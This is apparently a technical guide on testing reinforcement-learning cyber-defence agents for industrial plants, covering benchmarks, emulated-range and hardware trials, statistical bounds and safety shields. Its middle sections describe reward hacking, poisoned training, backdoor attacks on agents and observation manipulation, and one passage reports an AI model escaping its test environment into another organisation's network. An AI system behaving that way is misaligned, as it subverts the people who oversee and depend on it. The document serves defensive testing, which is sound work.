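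The mixed agent scored 25 points better against Meander than the BLine specialist, and 39 points better against BLine than the Meander specialist. However, it lost twice as many points against BLine as the BLine specialist did, and 18 more against Meander than the Meander specialist. When the test combined both attackers, the mixed agent scored −60.2 and the BLine specialist −61.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Reporting only the combined score would therefore hide how badly the BLine specialist does against Meander. The mixed agent had trained against both attackers, so none of its results shows how it would handle a new one.

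How much mixed training reduces performance may depend on the agent's design. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes agents that process the network as a graph of connected machines. An agent trained against both attackers did slightly better against Meander than one trained only against Meander.

Testers can also change an attacker's priorities while keeping its actions the same. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker of this kind, called Wrecker, that gains full control of machines faster, returns more often to those it already controls, and spends more time on disruption. Against Wrecker, KEEP's average fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. A harsher attacker would hurt any defender, so testers should rerun the baselines whenever they change the attacker. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) tested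 H-MARL Expert against attackers that learn. Over 200 episodes for each attacker design, the attackers completed the early stages of an attack every time and the later stages in roughly two thirds to four fifths of episodes.

Results for unfamiliar networks are mixed. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which defenders did much worse on layouts they had not trained on. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with an agent that handles each machine as a separate item, so the number of machines can vary. In a simple simulator with a maximum score of 100, agents trained on 10-machine networks averaged 96.3 on 20-machine networks, within a tenth of a point of agents trained on that size. However, all the machines were of one type,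 and a plant that adds an HMI or a PLC changes its mix of machine types.

For a plant, testers draw the remaining changes from the record of mismatches. They should also test changes in combination, because maintenance can cause slow resets and false alerts on the same day.

### Measuring what happens to the plant

A strategy can earn a higher reward without defending the network better. CAGE-4 actions can take several steps, and the simulator silently discards any command for an agent that is still busy. It still deducts a point if the discarded command was a restore. Both public defenders normally check whether they are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, its score fell by 146 points, more than doubling its loss, even though the simulator carried out the same actions at every step and the network was just as safe. The benchmark's reward tables omit the restore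 penalty, which also accounts for 40 of the 51 points between H-MARL Expert and KEEP.

Average reward measures only how well an agent has optimised its reward function, as Hicks and colleagues point out, and reward hacking is the extreme case of a good score without a good defence. They recommend also recording which machines the attacker hits and where the defender acts. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) takes a step in this direction by counting the attacker's successful disruptions per episode alongside reward. A plant needs measures that its operators would recognise:

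| Measure | What to count | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Time to containment | Minutes from the intruder's first foothold until the intruder controls no machine and regains none before the episode ends | Leaving out episodes without containment, which makes a poor agent look fast |
| Hosts lost | Every machine the intruder controlled at any moment, listed by role | Giving a PLC and an office laptop the same weight |
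| Minutes of lost view or control | Time in which operators cannot see part of the process or cannot send it commands | Counting only the outages the intruder caused |
| Needless interventions | Resets, restores and isolations of machines that had no intruder | Excusing every action that followed a false alert |

Operators' loss of view and control needs particular care, because the agent can cause it by isolating HMIs. The agent can also cut off its own view. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, blocking a machine stopped its security software from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer detect activity on it. Testers should record the agent's loss of view separately from the operators'.

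The number of needless interventions depends on how testers define them. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* counts a restore as needless only if no alert was visible, so a restore after a false alert counts as justified. In a simulator, testers can check the true state instead. In Rice and colleagues' tests, only 45.6% of KEEP's restores were correct by its own developers' criterion.

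Some test episodes should contain no intruder, because a plant operates without one most of the time. One needless reset per 100 steps amounts to about 29 resets a day if each step lasts 30 seconds, even though that rate may seem minor during an attack.

### Looking at the worst episodes

An average over many episodes can hide a rare disaster. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the expected loss in the worst part of a distribution, as Wang, Cao and Hu (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, define it. To estimate it from $n$ test episodes, testers sort the losses from largest to smallest and average the first $k$:

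$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L_{(i)}$$

Here $L_{(1)}$ is the largest loss, and $k$ is $n/10$ for the worst 10%.

Suppose testers record the minutes of lost control in 20 episodes. Agent A loses control for 4 minutes in every episode, so its average and its CVaR are both 4 minutes. Agent B loses control for 1 minute in 18 episodes, 10 minutes in one and 40 in another. Its average is lower, at 3.4 minutes, but its CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes is (40 + 10) / 2 = 25 minutes. If a tank overflows after 15 minutes without control, it overflows only in agent B's 40-minute episode.

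One agent that Symes Thompson and colleagues trained on 40-machine networks averaged 92.8 out of 100 on 10-machine networks, and three quarters of its episodes scored at least 93, but its worst episode scored 16.1. The reported spread of scores is about what one such collapse in 100 episodes would produce. In that case, the worst 10% of episodes could still average as much as 85, which looks harmless. Testers should therefore also report the single worst episode and replay it step by step to find out what went wrong.

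CVaR also needs far more data than an average over all episodes. In the 20-episode example, it averages only two episodes, so one more bad run could change it substantially. With 1,000 episodes it averages 100, but it still covers only harms that occurred in the test. The number of trials needed to rule out a rare harm is a separate calculation.

### Attacks on the agent itself

An intruder who knows about the defending agent may try to mislead it as well as attack the network. Hicks and colleagues mention an early training environment, FARLAND, in which the attacker could manipulate the agent's observations.

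To test this at a plant, testers first list the inputs an intruder could alter from each position. An intruder on an HMI can easily add traffic to that machine's packet count, but would find it harder to remove the regular polling of the PLCs. Testers then run the same attack twice, once with true inputs and once with false, missing or outdated ones, and compare the minutes of lost control. They should also check whether the agent's belief stays confident when the inputs contradict one another, because an uncertain agent can at least call an operator.

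*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) proposes a defence that detects abnormal inputs and replaces them with cleaned-up estimates. The paper tests it on general reinforcement-learning tasks, not on network defence. The tests first used attackers who did not know about the defence, then attackers who could access both the detector and the cleaning step. The second test is more informative for a plant, since an intruder may have weeks to study how the defence reacts.

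An intruder can also leave the agent's inputs intact and trigger real alerts on healthy machines to make the agent shut down the plant. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys that put the rate of false alerts at 20% to 32%, so an agent has to handle many of them even when no one is provoking them. A simple test uses an attacker that triggers alerts but never breaks into anything. The plant would lose no control if the agent did nothing, so any loss of control in this test is caused by the agent. Testers can gradually increase the number of alerts to find how many it takes before the agent interrupts production.

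Limits on intervention reduce this damage but create another weakness. The agent with a limit of 50 restores cannot restore anything after the fiftieth, so an intruder could provoke alerts until the limit is reached and then begin the real attack. Testers should run that sequence and compare the result with the same attack on an agent that still has its full allowance.

Corrupted training is harder to detect. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can poison a cyber-defence agent's training without access to the agent's model, even with only a partial view of the environment. As a defence, the paper proposed an inversion method, which applies the opposite of the change an attacker would probably make.

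A backdoor is hidden misbehaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the agent's inputs. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes an attack in which the adversary alters the agent's recorded rewards and observations after each training episode, while letting the agent learn a nearly optimal strategy for its ordinary task. Such an agent could pass every test described so far, because none is likely to contain the pattern. The paper studies reinforcement learning in general, but network-defence agents learn in the same way.

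Testers have to examine how the agent was made as well as how it behaves. They can check who was able to change the simulator, the training records and the finished network, and whether the file they tested is the one the plant will install. They can also retrain from a clean copy and look for situations in which the original and retrained agents act very differently, though ordinary variation between training runs will also cause some of these differences. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) advises developers to isolate their training systems to make them hard for an adversary to reach.

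Isolation does not help if the data were already contaminated when they arrived. Developers may base the simulator's normal traffic on a recording made while an intruder was in the plant's network. At the large Polish heat plant, the intruder had reached internal systems by the spring of 2025, months before the December attacks. An agent trained on traffic recorded in that period would have learned to treat any intruder traffic in it as normal. Before accepting a recording as clean, testers should check for evidence that no intruder was in the network when it was made.

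## Trials on emulated networks and physical equipment

Simulation can only expose faults that somebody built into the simulator. Problems such as a command stuck in a queue, or an employee switching an isolated machine back on, usually appear only when the agent works with real software. The next trials therefore run on emulated networks, and later ones on physical equipment. These trials are slow, so there are few of them, and most have been small. Le and Stadler's agents ranked in the same order on an emulator as in simulation, but the emulator had three supervisory hosts and two PLCs.

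*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, which Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues published in September 2026, covers five earlier studies that tried learned agents on networks of running machines, all with fewer than ten hosts. In one, Iturbe and colleagues trained agents directly on a network of four hosts and a digital measurement system. The attacker was that network's only user, and they do not mention false alerts.

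### A two-hour attack on 37 virtual machines

Nyberg and colleagues ran a much larger trial on Crate, the cyber range of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Their 37 virtual machines imitate the network of an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary records. Scripted users exchange emails, open files and work through remote desktops. A scripted administrator occasionally connects to a machine and runs commands, which can look much like an intrusion.

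The attacker is Lore, a program that chooses and carries out attacks by itself. In its guided setting, Lore heads for the payroll server and ignores machines off the fastest route. In its exploratory setting, it picks targets more randomly and can use more techniques. An episode lasts two hours, roughly the time Lore needs to reach its goals when nobody interferes.

The defender works in a loop that repeats every 30 seconds:

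1. The monitoring software, Wazuh, supplies any new alerts.
2. Translation rules turn the relevant alerts into attack steps, such as an attempt to exploit a vulnerability on the file server, and add them to a database.
3. The defender reads the database and either waits, switches off one machine, or blocks one machine's traffic with the other subnets.
4. The program sends the command and removes the disabled machine from the database.

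The defender has no command for switching a machine back on or unblocking it, so a mistake lasts until the end of the episode.

The trial compared four automated defenders. One does nothing, and another follows a hand-written rule to act against any machine with an attack step in the database. The other two are agents trained on two million simulated steps. They read the network as a graph of connected items, so the number of machines can change without retraining. One agent trained with perfect alerts, while the other trained with a 1% chance of a false alert and a 1% chance of a missed alert for each attack step.

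An outside party rated every machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In each 30-second period, the penalty for a compromised machine is the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. The penalty for a machine that the defender has switched off is its availability rating, and the penalty for a blocked machine is half its availability rating. For an ordinary office computer, the penalty is 7 if it is compromised, 5 if it is switched off and 2.5 if it is blocked.

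The results come from 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. Five people with experience in log analysis also acted as defenders.

| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned, perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
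| Learned, 1% alert noise | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | – | 2,956 | – | 2,875 |

*Average total cost per episode; lower is better.*

In all four conditions, the agent trained with noise beat the hand-written rule, which in turn beat the agent trained on perfect alerts. Against the guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender. Only the agent trained with noise ever did better than doing nothing, and only against the exploratory attacker.

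That last result is also the least certain. The thirty episodes were split over four conditions, so each figure in the table comes from only seven or eight. Against the exploratory attacker with users present, the noise-trained agent's cost had a standard deviation of 4,745, probably because it let Lore into the office computers' subnet in some episodes and not in others. Its average is therefore uncertain by about 1,700, and its lead of 2,278 over doing nothing could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a lead of that size, testers would need about 35 episodes of each defender in that condition alone, or 70 hours per defender. The agent's lead over the hand-written rule against the guided attacker is much more certain, because costs varied far less there.

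### Why doing nothing was hard to beat

The total cost is the damage from the attack plus the disruption from the defence. Against the guided attacker with users present, doing nothing resulted in a total cost of 2,883, all from the attack. The noise-trained agent reduced the damage to 1,655 but added 4,157 in disruption, or about 3.4 points of disruption for every point of damage it prevented. The exploratory attacker compromises many more machines, so a defence can prevent more damage. Against that attacker, the same agent reduced the damage from 10,875 to 3,032 and added 5,565 in disruption, or about 0.7 points for every point of damage prevented.

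The ranking therefore depends on how the owner weighs a compromise against an outage. With users present, the noise-trained agent would break even against the guided attacker only if a compromise counted 3.4 times as heavily as it does in the Swedish ratings. Without users, 1.25 times would be enough.

Most of the disruption came from false alerts. To measure them, Nyberg and colleagues ran the network with no attacker or defender and counted every reported attack step as a false alert. For each attack step, the average probability of a false alert in a 30-second period was 1.7% without users and 3.3% with them. At the higher rate, an agent watching 30 attack steps across the network would receive about one false alert every 30 seconds.

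One agent trained in a simulator where an attack step appeared in the database only if the attacker had really taken it, so training gave it no reason to discount any alert. It did even worse than the hand-written rule, probably because it also acted on alerts from neighbouring machines, while the rule acted only on the machine directly affected. With users present, the agent's disruption against the exploratory attacker was 12,456, equivalent to switching off more than ten office computers for the full two hours.

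Training with noise made the other agent wait more often. It waited in 94% of its decisions, compared with 88% for the rule and 85% for the agent trained on perfect alerts. But the noise in its training was milder than the noise it later encountered, and when users were present, its total cost against the guided attacker rose by about 80%. Nyberg and colleagues do not report retraining the agent with the measured rates, which would be an obvious next experiment.

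Another likely weakness is that the database stores each alert as a fact, with no estimate of the probability that it is true. Le and Stadler's belief filter can weaken a suspicion if later measurements do not support it. The Swedish agents could not do this unless they had learned it indirectly from the pattern of alerts.

### Five people at the same task

The human operators did far better than any automated defender. Against the exploratory attacker, the two participants had an average attack cost of 1,806, about the same as the most aggressive agent, but their disruption cost was only 1,069. Against the guided attacker, the three participants averaged a cost of 2,956, slightly worse than doing nothing, though one of them beat doing nothing with 2,372. Under the Swedish ratings, even a skilled person can evidently gain very little against such a narrow attack.

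Five people are too few to rank humans against agents precisely. The participants worked from Wazuh's own dashboard, where they could look at the events behind an alert, while the agents received only the translated attack steps, so some of the human advantage may come from better information. The participants also watched a network for two hours, presumably knowing that an attack was likely, whereas a plant's night shift has other work to do and usually gets no such warning.

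A plant can run the same comparison with its own operators on its own emulated network. It should give them the agent's inputs in some episodes and their normal screens in others. The difference in their performance would show how much of their skill depends on information the agent lacks.

### What carries over to a plant

This was an office network with no PLC and no physical process, so its cost figures do not apply directly to a plant, where neither of the agent's two commands is a safe default. Nyberg and colleagues consider the approach far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alerts.

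That sensitivity probably carries over to a plant, and may do more harm there because a plant usually ranks availability even higher than the Swedish scenario does. Traffic between an HMI and its PLCs is more regular than office traffic, so false alerts might be rarer on a quiet day. But maintenance could raise the false-alert rate, as users did in the Swedish network, where their presence roughly doubled it. The agent should therefore train on the rate measured during maintenance.

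Whether the agents can handle a changing network matters less. Nyberg and colleagues removed up to three machines before an episode and found no significant effect on any defender. They also note that a fixed layout may be a valid assumption for some industrial systems, which change less often than office networks do.

Episode length matters because an agent that cannot reverse its actions adds to the disruption with every false alert. Over a week, about as long as the attacker at the Polish heat plant spent exploring, even the restrained agent might have disconnected most of the network before the attack on the process began. Any trial for a plant should therefore include commands that return machines to service, and some episodes should last for days.

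### Mishaps as a checklist

Nyberg and colleagues give a rare and useful list of what went wrong during their experiments. Most of these faults could occur in any trial, including one at a plant.

| What happened | Effect on the trial | Check to make |
|---|---|---|
| A fault weakened the attacker for several rounds | Every defender looked good | Run the attacker without a defender each day and confirm that it reaches its goals |
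| The first version of the block command also cut a machine's link to the monitoring system | The agent received no more alerts from that machine | Issue each command once and confirm that alerts still arrive |
| Some commands never took effect, for example because a queue was full | The database listed running machines as disabled | Confirm every action through a separate channel |
| Simulated users switched machines back on | They undid the defender's work | Keep this behaviour in some episodes and see whether the agent notices |
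| Removing a compromised administrator account broke the machine | The response did more harm than the intruder | Try every action on a spare copy of each type of machine |
| The attacker's entry machine had no monitoring software | The defender could neither see nor disable that machine | Compare the list of machines with the list of those sending alerts |
| One type of attack step never matched an alert | The agent missed that step every time | Stage each attack step once and look for it in the agent's input |

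Silent failures are especially dangerous because they leave the agent with wrong information about the network. In the Swedish set-up, the program removed a machine from the database as soon as it had sent the command. If the command failed, the agent stopped considering a machine that was still running and possibly still under the intruder's control. A later alert brought the machine back into consideration, but only for one 30-second period. The program also started counting disruption when it sent the command, so some of the disruption in the results may never have happened. Nyberg and colleagues recommend checking the network for confirmation, but note that this is difficult when the action switches the machine off. At a plant, a network switch or a power meter could provide independent confirmation.

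The researchers eventually stopped the simulated users from switching machines on, which made the experiment easier to run but less realistic. An operator who loses an HMI will rightly try to restart it unless someone has explained that the agent disconnected it on purpose. The agent needs to detect that the machine is back, and the operator needs to know why it went down, but a trial cannot test either if it leaves out the operator's reaction.

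No one noticed during the evaluation that the monitoring software was missing. The researchers had intended the defender to be able to shut the attacker out completely, as it could in the simulator. Instead, Lore could keep scanning from its entry machine throughout the episode, and the scans kept producing alerts. Some of the agents' disruption may therefore be a reaction to an attacker they could not stop. A short rehearsal comparing the range with the simulator machine by machine would probably have revealed the difference.

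A technical error wiped the entire network, and the backups lacked some recent additions. Even with no users, attacker or defender present, Windows security software and the mail server generated events. The researchers restored the same stored copy of the network before every episode, then waited half an hour for it to settle. Testers who skip the wait may record start-up activity as an attack.

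### From the range to a vehicle

Physical equipment adds inertia, wear and delays that virtual machines lack. In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) took agents trained only in a simple simulator and ran them on a Milrem THeMIS, an uncrewed tracked military vehicle. The attacker changes the state of a component at random, for example by applying the brake or switching off the generator. The agent must restore the component so the vehicle reaches its destination in time.

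The agents ran first in the vehicle's own simulator and then for two days on the real vehicle. Most of the first day went to debugging. On the second day, the agents' commands reached the vehicle and changed the right components. The vehicle sped up, stopped abruptly when it was attacked, and started moving again when the agent responded. It behaved differently from the simulation because attacks and responses followed one another faster than the tracks could react.

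The trial by Madsen and colleagues showed that an agent trained in a simple simulator can control real equipment. They consider it a success, but they did not compare the two learning methods on the vehicle or measure how often it completed its mission. They also assumed that some other system detected every attack correctly, which removes the problem of false alerts that dominated the Swedish results. Even in the simulator, the better agent needed an average of 1,587 of the 1,800 steps allowed, and that average came from just three episodes.

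The jerky driving is a warning for plants. The agent's reward depended on whether the vehicle was moving in each step, but not on how often it started and stopped. An agent that rapidly stops and restarts a pump could wear it out or damage its pipework, and a simulator that records only whether the pump is on or off would not show this.

### Transfer in the UK programme

Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, a UK defence programme that ended in March 2025, tried several routes from simulation to hardware. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, from April 2025, describes the evaluation on one of them. Three other companies developed the agents, and QinetiQ, a defence company, tested them independently. The agent that performed best in PrimAITE, a simulator, moved on to PalisAIDE, a cyber range of virtual machines.

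The evaluators measured whether the network's users could still complete their missions. They first recorded performance with neither attack nor defence, then the effect of the attack, and then how well the agent restored the network. They also ran the agent without an attack to see whether it did harm by itself, a test missing from the Norwegian study and the published Swedish results. On moving to PalisAIDE, the evaluators found differences in how the two environments were configured, and they concluded that more varied training could make the agents more robust. QinetiQ gives no figures, so the size of any loss in performance is unknown.

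*ARENA* (2026) proposes a stricter way to measure such a transfer by keeping the attacker fixed and varying only the environment. If the attacker, the users and the network all change between simulator and range, testers can't tell which change caused a drop in performance. For a plant, testers could replay one attack against the same frozen agent in the simulator, on the emulator and on a testbed, and change the attacker only after comparing the results.

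In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, Miles, Farmer and colleagues (2024) report an early trial on physical equipment from another part of the UK programme. An agent called VIRA defended a testbed with sensors, servers, laptops and a small robot against a real three-stage attack. When the intruder set up a channel for remote commands, VIRA dismissed one alert and then blocked the specific connection. It also blocked the scanning that followed and an attempt to guess a login password. The researchers judged all three responses suitable and comparable to those of a human defender, but they do not say how many attacks they ran or how often VIRA blocked legitimate traffic. They acknowledge that most of the programme's work until then had been in simulators and that the largest network its agents had defended had about twenty nodes. VIRA later moved to a drone, and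 Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports that it was successfully integrated in the first field trials.

The trial closest to an industrial plant took place on a physical stand-in for the system that controls a warship's machinery. According to Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy that led this part of the programme, the agents grew out of the maritime research that produced the IPMSRL simulator. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory built a software layer between the agents and the equipment to reduce the sim-to-real gap. Such a layer can make the transfer much easier, but the trial then tests the layer as well as the agents, so a plant with a different layer would need a new trial.

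Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) describes a "world-first demonstration" of learned agents on a representative military industrial control system. The work was partly classified, and the company has published neither the number of attacks nor the outcomes. The demonstration shows that learned agents can operate on such equipment, but plant owners cannot use it to estimate how often the agents would fail. There appears to be no published trial of a learned response agent on a working production plant.

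A plant that cannot build a full testbed can connect real controllers to a simulated process, a setup called hardware in the loop. *PLCBench* (2026) uses this setup to measure how well AI agents attack PLCs, and much of its design would also suit trials of a defender. It keeps the manufacturers' own interfaces, measures the attacker's progress from independent evidence, and uses a separate procedure to repeat measurements on controllers that retain their state between runs. The agents completed attacks with a lasting physical effect, but not reliably.

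According to Booz Allen, the AI model that escaped its test environment in July ended up in another organisation's production network. A range with AI attackers therefore needs to be strictly isolated from the internet and from any working plant. Before each trial, testers should check this isolation by trying to reach an outside address from every machine in the range.

### How much a clean record proves

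Suppose an agent completes 20 episodes without a single harmful action. If the true probability of harm in an episode is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 episodes, the bound is about 14%. An agent that caused harm in one episode out of ten would still have a 12% chance of completing all 20 without causing harm. For a larger number of episodes $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$.

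| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on harm per episode | Running time at 50 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50 minutes |
| 5 | 45% | about 4 hours |
| 20 | 14% | about 17 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 50 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 250 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,500 hours |

A single successful demonstration rules out only an agent that fails almost every time. To bound the rate of harmful episodes at 1%, testers need about 300 episodes without a harmful action. That would take about 250 hours on the water-tank emulator, or 600 hours (25 days of continuous testing) with the two-hour episodes of the Swedish trial. If one episode contains a harmful action, testers need about 473 episodes in total to reach the same bound. If the developer changes the agent in response, testers have to start the count again.

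Even 1% may be far too high for ordinary operation. A year contains about 10,500 periods of 50 minutes, nearly all without an attack. An agent that caused harm in 1% of those periods would do so about 105 times a year. To show with 95% confidence that it causes harm less than once a year, testers would need about three years of operation without harm. On an emulator they could spread this over 36 copies and finish in a month, but hardly anyone could do that with physical equipment.

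The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and representative of conditions at the plant, and both are hard to achieve. If 300 episodes repeat only 12 different attacks, and the agent always reacts to the same attack in the same way, the 300 episodes count as only 12 and the bound is 22%. Varying the attacker's timing, the users' work and the state of the process helps if the variations can change what the agent does.

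A trial without maintenance work gives no bound for days with maintenance. Testers who want separate bounds for ten operating conditions have only 30 of their 300 episodes for each, which gives an upper bound of about 10% per condition. They should spend most of their episodes on the conditions in which a wrong action would do the most damage. They also need to write down what counts as harmful before the first episode, because they may be tempted to excuse a badly timed reset once the process has recovered.

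## Keeping the agent's own actions from harming the process

A badly timed reset can harm a plant even when the agent is right about the intruder, because the process keeps running while its controller restarts.

### When the response does the damage

Even a very short disturbance can harm the process. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) studied moving-target defences, which keep changing a network's addresses, in a simulated water treatment plant modelled on the SWaT testbed. Changing addresses at random times pushed the process outside its alarm limits 18 times in 50 half-hour runs, and made the average squared deviation from the set point 44 times as large as with no defence.

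The timing of lost messages mattered more than their number. RL-MTD, a learned defence that ignores the state of the process, lost 5.9% of network packets and had an error of 0.920. One version of BALLAST lost 11.3% but had an error of only 0.055, because it changed addresses only when the process could tolerate it. The plant's controllers run their program every 500 milliseconds, so a late command may leave a valve that should be moving in the wrong position for a full cycle. The delay makes no difference if the valve is holding still.

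Switching to a backup also carries a risk. *Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Cyber Attack Response in Nuclear Power Plants* (Vaddi, Zhao and Smidts, 2022) models the system that feeds water to a reactor's steam generator. The defender can switch from the main computer to a backup, then to manual control, and can replace the sensors with an approximate model of the process.

| Mode of operation | Assumed probability of core damage per step |
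|---|---|
| Main computer and sensors, no intruder | 0.001% |
| One switch made | 0.0033% |
| Two switches made | 0.0067% |
| Manual control with the approximate model | 0.01% |
| Any component in use compromised | 0.1% |

In the model, an intruder cannot compromise manual control with the approximate model, but this mode is ten times as dangerous as normal operation. Let $p$ be the probability that an intruder has compromised a component in use. Over a single step, waiting and full fallback are equally risky when

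$$10^{-3}\,p + 10^{-5}\,(1-p) = 10^{-4} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 9\%$$

Below 9%, falling back is more dangerous than waiting. The real threshold also depends on how long the fallback lasts, because the defender cannot switch back during an episode. The 0.01% is an assumption. Vaddi and colleagues interpolated the two values before it and left a physics-based model to later work. Their method is still useful for any plant because it measures an attack and the response to it on the same scale.

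A validator can start with a table like the one below, which shows how each action affects the operators' view of the process, their control of it and the plant's safety in a small process plant. Several of the table's prohibitions follow the hard constraints that *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out for a framework called ADS-OT.

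| Action | View | Control | Safety | Do not use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an HMI | Its screens go dead | No commands from it | Operators react more slowly to alarms | On the last working HMI; during start-up, shutdown or an alarm |
| Reset a PLC | Its readings stop | Its control loops stop | Level, pressure or temperature can drift | If the drift could reach a limit before the PLC restarts |
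| Restore a PLC's program | Its readings stop for longer | Old set points may return | The old program may not fit the equipment | While the equipment is running |
| Block write commands to a PLC | Unchanged | No remote changes to set points | Remote emergency commands fail | During recovery from a dangerous condition |
| Change network addresses | Brief gaps | Late or lost commands | A valve may stay in the wrong position | While a valve or pump is changing state |
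| Freeze remote sessions | Remote staff lose their screens | Engineers lose access mid-task | A PLC may be left with a half-loaded program | While someone is loading a program |
| Scan a PLC | It may stop responding | Its control loops may stop | As for a reset, but without warning | On fragile controllers, at any time |
| Isolate or reset a safety system | Its alarms may vanish | Normal control continues | Automatic shutdown may fail | At any time |
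| Record more network traffic | Unchanged | Unchanged if the link has capacity | None | When it would delay control messages |

The safety system is a separate set of controllers that shuts the process down when a reading reaches a dangerous level. Isolating it is especially risky because production continues normally, so operators may not notice the loss until they need a shutdown.

### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

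A reward should at least count the harm that the agent's own actions cause. *AlphaSOC* (Silva, Hickert and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simulated ship, where reconfiguring a device briefly takes it offline. The penalty for an offline device depends on the device's importance and is the same whether the attacker or the agent caused the outage. This encourages caution but does not rule out any action.

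Suppose an agent can reset a tank's PLC at once or wait until the tank is lower. Resetting at once gains 1 point each time because the intruder has less time. In one such reset out of 10,000, the tank overflows, with a penalty of 5,000 points. The average change in reward is

$$1 - \frac{5{,}000}{10{,}000} = +0.5$$

The best strategy under this reward is always to reset immediately. With 20 resets a day, the tank would overflow about every 500 days. A penalty above 10,000 would reverse the choice, but the developer must know how often an immediate reset causes an overflow to set the penalty correctly. A much larger penalty could teach the agent never to reset.

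Even a huge penalty can have little effect if the agent learns from samples and the accident is rare. In the nuclear study, core damage costs the defender $10 billion, while moving to a safer mode earns $10,000 or $20,000. With the study's learning rate of 0.4, one simulated accident lowers the estimated value of an action by $4 billion. Each later use of the action without an accident removes 40% of the remaining reduction, so less than $10,000 of it is left after 26 uses. In normal operation, an accident occurs about once in 100,000 steps, so the estimate would barely reflect the danger for most of the training. Vaddi and colleagues consider the learned strategies logical but had not yet tested how sensitive they are to the learning rate.

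A constrained decision process separates harm from ordinary costs. The agent minimises its expected cost, subject to a limit on expected harm:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}C_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t\right]\le h$$

Here $\pi$ is the response strategy, $C_t$ is the ordinary cost at step $t$, and $H_t$ is the harm, for example 1 if the tank overflows and 0 otherwise. The limit $h$ is the average number of overflows per episode that the owner will accept. The developer no longer has to decide how many minutes of intrusion equal one overflow. The power-grid study *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* takes this approach.

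But the limit applies to an average. With $h = 0.01$ and 50-minute episodes, a strategy that causes about 105 overflows a year satisfies it. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues rejected this kind of constraint because a single excursion can damage equipment. They chose a hard rule, which has to hold at every step:

$$a_t \in A_{\text{safe}}(x_t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the plant and $A_{\text{safe}}(x_t)$ is the set of actions allowed in that state. The agent may still learn from penalties, but its permission to act no longer depends on what it has learned.

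### How a shield checks an action

A shield enforces the hard rule from outside the agent. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that a shield changes an action only when it has to, so a permitted action goes through unaltered. For a plant, the sequence could be as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as resetting the PLC that controls a tank.
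2. The shield reads the tank level, the positions of valves and pumps, active alarms and the operating mode. If a required reading is missing or too old, it refuses the action.
3. It looks up the fixed prohibitions for that operating mode.
4. It predicts the process for as long as the action could take, including a safety margin.
5. If the action passes, the shield sends it on. Otherwise it blocks the action or substitutes a permitted one.
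6. It logs the proposal, the readings, the rule it applied and the action that the plant actually received.
7. If the agent stops responding or the process approaches a limit, a simple controller that engineers have already verified takes over.

Suppose the water level in a tank is 700 mm, its upper limit is 800 mm, and it rises by 0.5 mm a second while the inlet valve is open. If the PLC can take four minutes to restart, the level could reach 820 mm, so the shield blocks the reset. The shield could instead close the inlet valve and then allow the reset, provided the valve stays closed while the PLC is down and the tank holds enough water for its users.

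BALLAST's shield uses a digital twin, a neural network model of the plant that receives live readings and predicts the next ten seconds. For one tank with alarm limits of 500 and 800 mm, the shield keeps a guard band of 30 mm inside each limit and adds about 11 mm for prediction error, so it allows an address change only if the predicted level stays between about 541 and 759 mm. Ten seconds is reasonable for an address change, which takes milliseconds, but a shield for PLC resets would have to predict several minutes ahead, where errors would probably be larger.

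None of the 50 runs with the shield left the alarm limits, while there were eight violations without it. Removing the shield also removed the only part of the reward that referred to the physical process, so the unshielded agent had no incentive to protect the tanks. The comparison therefore does not show that a shield works better than a penalty.

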